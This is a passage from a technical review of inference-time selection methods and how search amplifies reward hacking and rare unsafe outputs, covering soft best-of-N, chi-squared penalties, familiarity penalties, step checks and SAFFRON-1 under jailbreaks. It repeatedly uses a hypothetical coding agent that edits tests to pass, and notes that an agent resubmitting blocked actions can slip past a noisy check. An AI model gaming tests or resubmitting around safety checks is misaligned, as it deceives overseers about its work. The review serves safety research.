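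Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates but always picks the one with the top score, so it gives no extra protection against an output that the scorer ranks first. It can make such an output up to μ + 1 times as likely, where μ + 1 is the average number of candidates. With an average of ten, the chosen output's mean percentile is 90.1, compared with 90.9 for best-of-10. The advantage of this rule is that μ can be any value from zero upwards, so a designer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly without a huge pool.

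*HedgeTune* is their procedure for setting N, λ or μ. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting at which stronger selection stops improving true reward. For λ, this is the value at which proxy and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs the rule selects. Below that value, outputs with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true rewards, so raising λ helps, but above it they tend to have lower ones.

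Calibration is needed only once, but it requires true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger model acting as judge, or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. A small calibration set is also unlikely to contain the proposer's rarest outputs, and an exploit missing from the set cannot affect the chosen setting.

### How much of search's gain survives?

Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft best-of-N on a reward flaw they had designed. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model from 2023, wrote 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt, and a second Pythia-1.4B scored them. The researchers set the true reward equal to this score, except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When the flaw affected only the top 5% and there were roughly 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more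 true reward than best-of-N.

Their second experiment used trained reward models. The proposer was again a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxies had only 44 million parameters. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true rewards. The researchers trained the proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and had each one score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When reward hacking appeared, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the peak true reward and stayed there. When the proxy consistently opposed the true reward, the best λ was 0, which means no selection. These models are far smaller and older than those now in use, and both experiments measured reward without testing whether safety-trained behaviour survives.

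Best-of-N performs at its best if the designer finds the right N, and it uses fewer samples than soft best-of-N. Gui and colleagues found that capping N was competitive with soft best-of-N, and that few cases needed either remedy. Across 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, adding candidates eventually lowered accuracy only on code generation, although each prompt had only 32 responses to choose from. Soft best-of-N is most useful when N is already large for other reasons.

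A well-tuned random choice loses little accuracy. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combined the scores of four small language models on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, using weights tuned on 200 questions. They compared drawing an answer at random based on those combined scores with taking the top-scoring answer.

| Proposer | Single sample | Weighted random draw | Top score |
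|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The random draw kept 86% to 93% of the improvement over a single sample. But the tuning had favoured large weights, so the draw was usually close to taking the top score.

A λ that is too large gives little protection. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested soft best-of-N with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice and chat benchmarks. As N grew, true reward rose and then fell, much as it did under best-of-N. With a fixed λ, the output distribution settles as N grows, but it may settle well past the peak in true reward. Hsu and colleagues also found that the distribution of high scores varied greatly among 500 chat prompts, and argue that no fixed degree of softness suits them all. *HedgeTune*,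 as Khalaf and colleagues used it, sets one value for many prompts.

Aminian and colleagues ran the language-model test that comes closest to measuring safety. They used prompts from AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions meant to provoke harmful answers. OLMo-2 1B wrote the responses, and another model judged the chosen ones. When a weak reward model did the scoring, the judge's ratings fell at large N (the number of responses sampled per prompt), but they fell less with a weighted random choice than with the top score. In their theory, taking the top score is better when the scores contain no error. They did not report how often the model refused.

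### Seventy-five candidates for a robot arm

In the robot-control study discussed earlier, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured task performance and safety violations on the same runs. The proposer, π0.5, controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They gave it 20 simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 60 cases. The arm had to move objects while following rules about how to grasp them and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands.

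At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. The scorer simulated each sequence for five control steps, weighting safety and progress equally, and the arm carried out the sequence with the highest score. The researchers built three faults into the scorer's simulation without changing the environment the arm acted in: random errors of about 10 cm in predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly. Each setting had 600 runs. A run counted as a safe completion if the arm finished the task with no violation.

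| Scorer | Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single sample | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | Top of 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | Top of 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Position errors | Softened, λ = 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | Top of 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too weak | Softened, λ = 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | Top of 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
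| Arm too strong | Softened, λ = 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Taking the highest-scoring of 75 gave 47.0% safe completion and 9.1% violations, averaged over the three faults. The faulty scorers achieved about half of the perfect scorer's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

Softening improved both measures for every fault, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The softened rows show the better results from four values of λ, all tried on the same cases. The largest improvement in safe completion is 4.3 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference is about 2.9 points if the runs are independent. Oddly, two faulty scorers with softening beat the perfect scorer without it, perhaps by chance or perhaps because even the perfect scorer looks only five steps ahead.

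The best λ also varied from fault to fault, and no single value was best for both measures under all three. At λ = 0.5, most of the gain from search disappeared. λ applies to scores divided by their typical spread, so the choice at λ = 16 is barely random, and a candidate one spread below the winner is about nine million times less likely to be chosen. The softening that worked best for the weak arm mostly affected choices between near-tied candidates, so it did almost nothing to limit amplification.

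Failures were larger on some tasks than on average. On the hardest human-safety tasks, when the scorer's simulation made the arm too strong, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group after seeing the results, but the pattern held when they raised the runs per case from 10 to 18. In one task, placing a banana, every run finished, but violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50.

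To find out why, the researchers looked for decisions where the scorer had predicted no violation but the chosen action caused one. For position errors, they took saved decisions from 40 of the cases, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining one with the most progress. This picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when they used the first five candidates and in 161 when they used all 75. Part of that rise may come from 268 decisions that the first count left out because none of the five candidates looked safe. But similar errors also rose in counts without such exclusions, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. A filter that relies on the same faulty predictions cannot remove these actions.

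The researchers also tried tuning the weights on safety and progress against the true reward, following Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's method. For the weak arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1% on cases not used for tuning. For position errors, the tuned weight on safety was zero. Safe completion rose by about two percentage points, and violations rose by 0.7 points.

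### Majority-of-the-Bests

Another way to avoid relying on one high score is to choose the answer that wins most often. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) draws N candidates once, then forms thousands of smaller sets by picking m of them at random, with repeats allowed. The highest-scoring candidate in each set counts as one vote for its final answer, and the rule returns the answer with the most votes.

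The set size m has to be much smaller than N. If m equalled N, the top-scoring candidate would appear in about 63% of the sets and win each of those, so the rule would return the best-of-N answer. Setting m to the square root of N worked nearly as well as the best choice of m. Resampling adds negligible computation because the proposer doesn't have to generate more text.

Picking the most common winner across repeated best-of-N runs helps when best-of-N is unreliable but still gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. On one mathematics question, a single sample was correct 30% of the time, and best-of-N was correct less than 80% of the time however many candidates it drew. Picking the most common winner makes the correct answer nearly certain in such a case, but it makes a wrong answer nearly certain if that answer wins most often.

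*Majority-of-the-Bests* beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, proposer and reward model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, with 128 candidates from Qwen2.5-3B and one of the two reward models, its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 66.4% for a plain majority vote and 64.0% for best-of-N. These results cover only accuracy.

The vote should also suppress some rare exploits. If one candidate in 100 exploits the scorer and gets the top score, about 9.6% of sets of ten will contain such a candidate, so the exploit gets about 9.6% of the votes. It loses if another answer gets more, but it could win on a hard problem where the honest attempts all disagree. The method also needs short final answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, which rules out most essays, programs and sequences of agent actions.

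### Unsafe outputs with accurate scores

A weighted random choice helps when the highest scores are wrong. It helps much less when an output works but is unsafe, such as a program that passes every test by using a stolen password. The robot's scorer sometimes chose an action despite predicting a violation, because the action's progress outweighed the penalty. This can happen even if every prediction is correct.

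The coding agent that edits tests in 1 of 1,000 samples shows this limitation. With a pass-or-fail score, an edited test suite and an honest solution both score 1, so they get the same weight in the random choice. The table compares best-of-1,000 with soft best-of-1,000 at λ = 5.

| Honest solutions | Edited tests, top score | Edited tests, softened | Honest solution returned, top score | Honest solution returned, softened |
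|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 samples | 43% | 10% | 43% | 10% |
| 30% of samples | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 98% |

On the hard tasks, softening makes edited tests much rarer because it often returns a failed attempt instead. Honest solutions also become rarer by the same factor, as the middle row shows.

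## Can unlikely candidates be penalised without losing good ones?

Soft best-of-N uses only the scores, so it treats an honest fix and an edited test suite the same when both pass, even if the proposer rarely edits tests. Safety training makes bad behaviour unlikely, so a designer might want the selection rule to penalise unlikely candidates.

Some selection rules penalise a candidate for having a low probability under the proposer. Others penalise how far selection shifts the whole distribution of outputs, which limits how much more likely selection can make any output, however rare it was before. A newer approach penalises candidates that look unlike the scorer's training data, because its scores are probably least reliable for them.

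### A candidate's own probability

The simplest rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

r(y) + β × log M(y),

where r(y) is the score, M(y) is the proposer's probability for that exact text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The trouble is that log M(y) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so it falls with almost every word.

Suppose the coding agent solves a task honestly in 30% of samples and edits the tests in 1 of 1,000. An honest fix takes 300 tokens, editing the tests takes 20, and each token lowers the log-probability by about 0.5 nats. The log-probability of a typical honest fix is then log 0.3 − 150, or about −151. For the edit it is log 0.001 − 10, or about −17. The penalty therefore strongly favours the edit, even though the agent edits tests 300 times less often, because the 30% is spread over an enormous number of possible honest fixes, each very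 improbable.

The p in the earlier ceilings is the combined probability of every text that shows a behaviour, so the log-probability of one text is a poor guide to it. Unusual wording, a rare name or an original method also lowers an answer's probability, and a proof that depends on a surprising step is least likely at that step. Harmful answers, however, can be likely. Larsen sampled small safety-trained models repeatedly and found requests they complied with about half the time. Dividing the log-probability by length removes the bias against long answers but still favours formulaic ones.

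*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested this penalty under the name KL-regularised best-of-N. The two penalties are the same because a rule that always returns y has a KL divergence of −log M(y) from the proposer. The researchers used a version of Mistral 7B to generate 128 answers per prompt for three sets of prompts, covering general instructions, helpfulness and harmlessness. They used five reward models, one at a time, to score the answers. A sixth supplied the true reward, which determined whether each rule's answer beat the one from plain best-of-N, with ties counting as half a win. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty on separate prompts.

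| Rule | Win rate against best-of-N, range over 15 settings |
|---|---|
| Score plus log-probability | 13.9% to 50.0% |
| Score minus distance from the other candidates | 49.0% to 62.2% |
| Score minus a penalty for short answers | 49.9% to 54.8% |
| Random sample, ignoring the score | 0.8% to 52.7% |

The log-probability penalty never beat plain best-of-N. In all 15 settings, tuning picked the weakest penalty available, which suggests that removing the penalty would have worked better still. With two of the five scorers, selection with the penalty did worse than a random sample on all three sets of prompts. The likely reason is that log-probability correlated strongly with the answer's length (−0.85 to −0.92) but only weakly with its true reward (−0.22 to 0.09).

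The distance penalty, which uses a measure called the Wasserstein distance, avoids this problem by comparing meanings. A separate model turns each candidate into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the rule penalises each candidate by its average distance from the others. A long or oddly worded answer is not marked down if it makes the usual points. The penalty was most useful when the scorer was bad. Its 62.2% win rate came on harmlessness prompts with a scorer whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true reward, and even a random sample beat best-of-N slightly more than half the time in that setting. With the most accurate scorer, the distance penalty won 49.9% of comparisons on each set of prompts. It also requires comparing every pair of candidates, so the computation grows with the square of N.

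Ichihara and colleagues also tried drawing a candidate at random with probability proportional to M(y)e^(r(y)/β). This rule is robust in theory because it maximises the average reward under the worst scorer errors in a certain set, but it did worse than a random sample in 10 of the 15 settings. Errors in this set can overrate a text by up to β × log(1/M(y)), so the rule guards most against overrating long answers, whether or not the scorer does that. The rule also counts each candidate's probability twice, because the candidates already come from M.

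### Token cut-offs

Most systems that generate text already discard the least likely tokens at each step. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens. *Top-p* (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9, the discarded tokens hold at most 10% of the probability, so any token more likely than that is kept. A token with a 2% probability is kept if many others are about as likely, but not if one token has 95%.

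A cut-off can remove a rare behaviour completely if the behaviour depends on one unlikely token. If a single token with a probability of 0.1% commits the coding agent to editing the tests, top-p sampling will usually rule that token out. But the same rate of about 1 in 1,000 can come from ten successive tokens that each have a probability of 50%, and then the cut-off removes none of them. Cut-offs also make the model's usual behaviour more frequent. If a model begins its response by complying with a harmful request 92% of the time and by refusing 8% of the time, top-p sampling at 0.9 can remove the refusals.

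With p = 0.9, rescaling can make each surviving token up to 1.11 times as likely. Over 200 tokens, this compounds and can make a particular text up to 1.4 billion times as likely. A cut-off therefore doesn't usefully limit how much rescaling can raise the probability of a whole answer.

Cut-offs also appear to cost some quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models that developers have tuned to human preferences. In the ideal case, such a model gives each text y a probability q(y) proportional to p(y)e^(r(y)/β), where p is the model before tuning and r is the reward used in tuning. Taking logarithms gives

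log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

In a large collection of samples from the tuned model, the average of log q(y) is close to a fixed number. The averages of log p(y) and r(y)/β therefore add up to nearly a constant, so a collection with a higher average reward has a lower average log-likelihood under the original model.

The algebra covers ordinary samples from the tuned model. Tan and colleagues tested whether the trade-off also holds across sampling methods, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned for helpfulness. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, then resampled the answers into 50,000 large collections. Across these collections, average log-probability under the original model and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. At temperature 1, every cut-off they tried raised likelihood and lowered reward compared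 with ordinary sampling. Because the collections come from only 25 settings, they provide weaker evidence than 50,000 independent collections would.

Likelier individual answers tended to be better (rank correlation +0.38), but collections with a higher average likelihood were worse. A designer who checks only individual answers could therefore conclude that likelihood is a good guide, set a minimum likelihood, and lower the average reward.

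The choice of model used to calculate the probabilities also matters. The trained dispositions are the tuned model's probabilities. Likelihood under the original model measures how typical an answer was before tuning, so penalising answers for which it is low would push selection away from some of the behaviour that training added.

### Limiting the shift of the whole distribution

Huang and colleagues made *InferenceTimePessimism* to let a designer set the strength of selection separately from the number of candidates. Let w(y) be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of output y. The algorithm aims for the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the average of (w − 1)² over the proposer's outputs. The algorithm doesn't penalise any text for being improbable.

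Chi-squared divergence squares w, so it penalises large amplification heavily even when few outputs are affected. The earlier rule that raised one behaviour from one in a million to one in 100 has a smaller KL divergence than best-of-2, but its chi-squared divergence is about 50, compared with about 0.17 for best-of-2.

The best distribution under this penalty has a simple form:

w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β if r(y) is above λ, and 0 otherwise.

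The threshold λ is the value that makes the weights average 1 over the proposer's outputs. If the scores are percentile ranks from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Outputs below the 80th percentile are never selected, those at the 90th become five times as likely as before, and those at the top become ten times as likely. The average selected output is at the 93rd percentile. Under the same limit of a tenfold increase in any output's likelihood, the average is at the 91st percentile for best-of-10 and the 95th for a quantilizer.

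To sample from this distribution, the algorithm first draws N responses, scores them, and finds the λ that makes their weights average 1. Finding λ only requires sorting the scores and going through them once. The algorithm then calculates M, the largest weight any output could have, which is 10 in the example.

The algorithm then uses *rejection sampling*. It draws up to N new responses in turn, accepts each with probability w(y)/M, and returns the first it accepts. In the example, it always accepts a response at the very top, accepts one at the 90th percentile half the time, and never accepts one below the 80th. It needs about ten draws on average to accept a response. If it accepts none of the N responses, it returns one more ordinary sample. The experiments instead used the same N responses for both stages, and fell back on best-of-N if the algorithm accepted none.

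The weight calculation doesn't use a candidate's probability under the proposer, so an original solution that the proposer writes once in a million samples gets the same weight as a common solution with the same score. The original solution stays rare only because no weight can be very large. If scores lie between 0 and 1, λ can't be lower than the average score minus β, so no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β.

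A KL penalty can allow much larger weights. The weights are proportional to e^(r(y)/β), so the largest possible weight is e^(1/β). The table shows both penalties applied to the coding agent with a pass-or-fail score, assuming exact sampling.

| Penalty | Largest amplification | Edited tests, task never solved honestly | Honest solution, task solved in 30% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 11 | 1.1% | 99.7% |
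| KL, β = 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.7% |
| KL, β = 0.417 | 11 | 1.1% | 82% |

With the same limit on amplification, the chi-squared rule performs much better on the easy task than the other penalty does. However, neither penalty makes a rare honest solution likely to be selected. If the agent solves a task honestly once in 1,000 samples, the chi-squared rule with β = 0.1 selects that solution only 1.1% of the time, the same rate as for edited tests.

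### Why performance has a floor

The scorer's average error on selected outputs can be as large as √(average of w²) times its typical error, ε. For best-of-N, the average of w² grows with N. In the percentile example, the limit on average error is about 22ε for best-of-1,000 and 2.6ε for the chi-squared rule with β = 0.02. Drawing more responses doesn't change the chi-squared limit, because β stays the same.

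Huang and colleagues turned this into a bound on the true reward lost relative to a better way of answering. With constants dropped, and once N is somewhat larger than 1/β, the loss is at most about

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient from the best-of-N bound. N doesn't appear, so the guarantee stays in place however many responses the algorithm draws. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the best β is ε/√C = 0.005, and the three terms add up to 0.06. The corresponding figure for best-of-N was 0.14 at its best N and 0.32 at N = 1,000. They also proved that no algorithm with the same access to the proposer and scorer can generally lose less than a constant times √C × ε.

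This property is called *scaling-monotonic*, but the theorem only guarantees that true reward won't fall below a certain level as N grows. If reward starts above that level, it can still fall. The best β also depends on C and ε, which a designer rarely knows. Reaching the lower loss takes roughly √C/ε = 200 responses, whereas best-of-N does best with 86.

The β that is best for quality can also be poor for safety. At β = 0.005, the rule can make an output up to 201 times as likely, so a 1-in-1,000 behaviour could rise to 20%. Best-of-86, the best cap in the same example, limits it to 8.2%. Keeping the behaviour near 1% requires β = 0.1, which gives a bound on lost reward of about 0.42, almost the same as for best-of-10. The floor prevents large N from doing extra harm, but designers must still trade quality against safety.

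### How InferenceTimePessimism performed

For each question, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. The table compares the two rules on GSM8K. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single sample.

| Proposer | Weakest scorer, best-of-8,192 | Weakest scorer, chi-squared penalty | Strongest scorer, best-of-8,192 | Strongest scorer, chi-squared penalty |
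|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the smallest of the four reward models, the penalty prevented the damage from a large search but added little else. With the largest, there was no damage to prevent. Three of the four differences are small, but Mistral 7B lost about ten percentage points of its gain, far more than the standard errors of about 1.8 points.

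The comparison favours the penalty, because the researchers report its results at the best β while fixing best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. They say the two rules perform similarly when N is also well tuned. The Mistral result is therefore rather odd, since a small enough β should give nearly the same choices as best-of-N. They probably didn't try low enough values.

The pattern was the same on a harder set of mathematics problems. With the weakest scorer, Mistral 7B gained 10.3% under the penalty and lost 20.1% under best-of-N. With the strongest scorer, it gained 91.4% under the penalty and 102.1% under best-of-N. On college mathematics and chemistry questions, most differences were too small to separate from noise, as were those on 128 chat prompts, where GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

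Huang and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's main advantage does not show on right-or-wrong tasks. On these tasks, the ideal is to sample only correct answers, which makes each of them more likely by the same factor. According to their theory, a well-tuned best-of-N is already nearly optimal in such cases. They expect a larger advantage on finer measures of quality, such as whether a proof is correct throughout, but have not tested this.

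Penalising unlikely candidates was unnecessary on one GSM8K question, where the strongest scorer's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. Best-of-N with enough candidates would always answer that question correctly, so a penalty could only reduce accuracy.

### Penalising what looks unfamiliar to the scorer

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that distribution-level penalties are too conservative. InferenceTimePessimism limits every departure from the proposer's usual behaviour, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about it, and this can stop better but unusual answers from being selected. Their method instead lowers the scores of individual answers that the scorer may be misjudging.

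The *caution* method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning. To encourage an agent to explore, researchers train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and reward the agent for reaching situations where the prediction error is large. A large error suggests that the situation is new. Caution uses the same kind of error as a reason to distrust a candidate.

The fixed network is the first ten layers of the reward model, which convert an answer into a set of internal *features*. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these features from the proposer's own answers to practice questions. It needs no labels saying which answers are correct. During a search, the selection rule returns the candidate with the highest value of

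score − λ × (squared prediction error),

after putting both quantities on the same scale. Calculating the penalty costs about as much as calculating the score.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the proposer and a small reward model as the scorer, and trained the predictor on at most 5,000 answers to GSM8K's training questions. They then tested the rule on GSM8K's test questions, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The table gives accuracy.

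| Benchmark | Scorer alone, best N | Scorer alone, N = 512 | Scorer and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At 512 candidates, the penalty improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, but much of the gain was accuracy that a smaller search would not have lost. On GSM8K, the rule combining the score with the penalty beat plain best-of-N at its best setting by 1.8 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, it did worse than best-of-N with the right cap on the number of candidates, though a designer wouldn't know that cap in advance. On those two benchmarks, ignoring the score and picking the most familiar answer worked better than the combined rule.

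Accuracy depended a good deal on the strength of the penalty, λ, which ranged from 0 (scorer alone) to 1 (penalty alone). On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. The best range was 0.6 to 0.8, but the other benchmarks suggest that a stronger penalty works better when the scorer is less reliable.

The choice of features mattered too. When the fixed network had random weights instead of the reward model's, GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9% for every λ. A more accurate predictor didn't help, because a predictor that also does well on strange answers can't identify them as strange. Versions that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but ended with accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones.

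Some of the improvement probably comes from answer format. The instructions asked the model to put its final number after a row of hash signs. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the hash signs. The penalty moved it down to 996th place and raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues attribute the penalty's strong performance when used alone partly to its removal of badly formatted answers. This is a real gain on a school mathematics benchmark, but a program that checked for hash signs might have achieved some of it.

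Their theory supports the method only in a simplified setting, where all features are normally distributed and the scorer correctly scores the few that matter but also rewards some that don't. If the wrongly rewarded features vary as much as the relevant ones, best-of-N gets about 71% of the best available true reward, while caution approaches 100% as N grows. But the true reward under best-of-N never falls as N grows in this setting, so the theory doesn't reproduce the decline that the method is meant to prevent.

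The criticism of distribution-level penalties is at least partly fair, since the Mistral 7B result shows how much InferenceTimePessimism can lose with a good scorer. But its conservatism also limits how much more likely it can make an output, and caution lacks this limit. Caution is best-of-N with a corrected score, so at N = 512 it can still make an output almost 512 times as likely if the corrected score ranks that output first. Yu and colleagues also combined their penalty with the chi-squared rule and with soft best-of-N. On GSM8K, the combinations were about as stable as the penalty alone, so a designer could probably have both the limit and the correction.

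### Would these penalties preserve safety training?

Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy or a reward for helpfulness. Ichihara and colleagues included harmlessness prompts, but a reward model judged the answers, and the proposer had been trained only on example conversations, not on human preferences. They did not measure whether selection preserved its refusals. On those prompts, log-probability correlated with the true reward at only 0.09, so likely answers were hardly more harmless than unlikely ones. The correlation could well be higher in a model with thorough safety training, because a standard refusal is short and common. A log-probability penalty might then preserve refusals of harmful requests, but it would also favour needless refusals of harmless ones.

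Yu and colleagues expect caution to work for safety tasks too, though they haven't tested it. Whether it works would depend on which answers the predictor learns from. If the coding agent edits tests in 1 of 1,000 samples, 5,000 training answers would include about five edits, perhaps few enough that edits would still look unfamiliar. If it edits tests in 5% of samples, there would be about 250, and the predictor would probably learn to treat them as normal. An original solution that appears in 1 of 1,000 samples would also have only about five examples, so it could receive as large a penalty as the rare edits. The designer could remove known exploits from the training answers and add good original solutions, but someone would have to label them.

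## Do safety checks at every step catch what search would select?

A candidate's probability, or its unfamiliarity to the scorer, is only indirect evidence of harm. A *step check* is meant to detect harm directly, before the search builds on a partial answer or an agent carries out an action. Search makes the check's misses more serious, because it will select a harmful candidate that the check missed if that candidate also has the highest score.

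### How a check enters a search

The simplest way to use a check is to remove every candidate it flags. The remaining candidates keep their relative odds, so a check that catches 90% of some behaviour has roughly the same effect as training that makes the behaviour ten times rarer. The earlier ceilings on best-of-N then apply to the tenth of that behaviour that gets through.

A designer can instead lower the score of a suspicious candidate. This leaves more candidates to choose from, but the search will still select a suspicious one if its original score is far enough above the others, as sometimes happened with the robot arm.

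The system can also ask the proposer to revise the candidate. Revision can produce a safe answer when none of the original samples was safe, which filtering and penalties can't do. But the feedback changes the context, so the proposer's measured rate of bad behaviour may no longer apply.

A safety check that evaluates each step separately will pass a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm, whichever method the designer uses.

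### Missed candidates and false alarms

Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe and the check misses 10% of those. A single sample is then unsafe and passes the check 0.1% of the time. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes is about 9.5%, and search selects it if it scores highest. The table assumes that an unsafe candidate that passes always scores highest, and that each miss is independent.

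| Candidates | Unsafe output, no check | Check misses 10% | Check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Best-of-100 sampling with the weaker check is more dangerous than a single sample with no check. To cancel out the added risk from sampling N candidates, a check must miss no more than about one in every N unsafe candidates.

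Misses may also cluster on certain prompts, as bad behaviour itself can. If the check misses every unsafe candidate on a tenth of prompts and none on the rest, the average for best-of-100 falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the rate on the affected prompts is 63%, the same as with no check.

Other misses are random, so a check can block an action on one attempt and pass the same action on the next. If a check misses 10% of the time, an agent that keeps resubmitting a blocked action will get it through within seven attempts more than half the time. Storing earlier verdicts prevents this only if the agent resubmits exactly the same action.

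False alarms add up over long tasks. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and each flag stops the task, it interrupts about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks. Search reduces these interruptions because it can use another candidate when the check flags one. The next table compares a lenient check with a strict one on a 50-step task, again with 1% of proposals unsafe. A task counts as interrupted if the check flags every candidate at any step.

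| Check | Candidates per step | Some unsafe step runs | Harmless task interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 10%, wrongly flags 1% | 1 | 4.9% | 39% |
| Lenient | 4 | 18% | under 0.001% |
| Strict: misses 1%, wrongly flags 10% | 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Strict | 4 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The strict check is useless to an agent that proposes one action at a time, but it works well with four candidates per step. A designer who adds search should therefore also make the check stricter. But the figures for interruptions are probably too low, because false alarms on the four candidates are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the task requires deleting a file and the check flags all deletions, generating four candidates won't prevent an interruption.

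### SAFFRON-1 and the cost of checking every branch

Search can also maximise a safety score. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this when a jailbreak (an input designed to get around safety training) had already defeated the model's usual refusals. The proposer was Llama 3 8B, and the scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still produced a harmful answer, with equal computation for each search method.

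| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Beam search and tree search, which usually beat best-of-N at mathematics, did worse here. Best-of-N runs the scorer once per finished answer, while a search that compares K continuations runs it K times at each comparison. Increasing the number of continuations in beam search from two to four cut harmful answers from 78% to 56%, but took 2.6 times as much computation. This disadvantage probably depends on how often a search runs its scorer. An agent that checks whole commands runs it far less often than a system that checks individual tokens.

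SAFFRON-1 is a beam search that uses less compute for scoring. Its reward model predicts the safety score of every possible next token in a single call, so comparing 50 continuations takes no more calls than comparing two. Qiu and colleagues trained it to reproduce Llama Guard's scores on about four million partial texts. For each text, they used only the token that came next, because scoring all the alternatives would have taken too much compute. On a scale from −10 to 10, most of its predictions were within one point of Llama Guard's. The search also stores the calculations for a shared opening once instead of repeating them for every branch.

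Some tokens never appear in the training texts, so part of the score for each of them keeps its arbitrary starting value. A search for the highest score might choose such a token because its score is wrong. SAFFRON-1 therefore bans these tokens and considers only tokens that survive a top-p cut-off. The ban is a cruder version of the caution penalty from the last section. Many of the banned tokens are from languages other than English, so the model would presumably struggle to answer in those languages.

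On HEx-PHI, widening the search from one branch to 64 reduced harmful answers from 82.7% to 33.6%, but a third of the attacks still succeeded even though the search optimised only for safety. Qiu and colleagues capped answers at 32 tokens and judged quality from a few example responses to harmful requests. They did not measure performance on harmless requests, so any loss of capability is unknown.

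### InferenceGuard's safety budget

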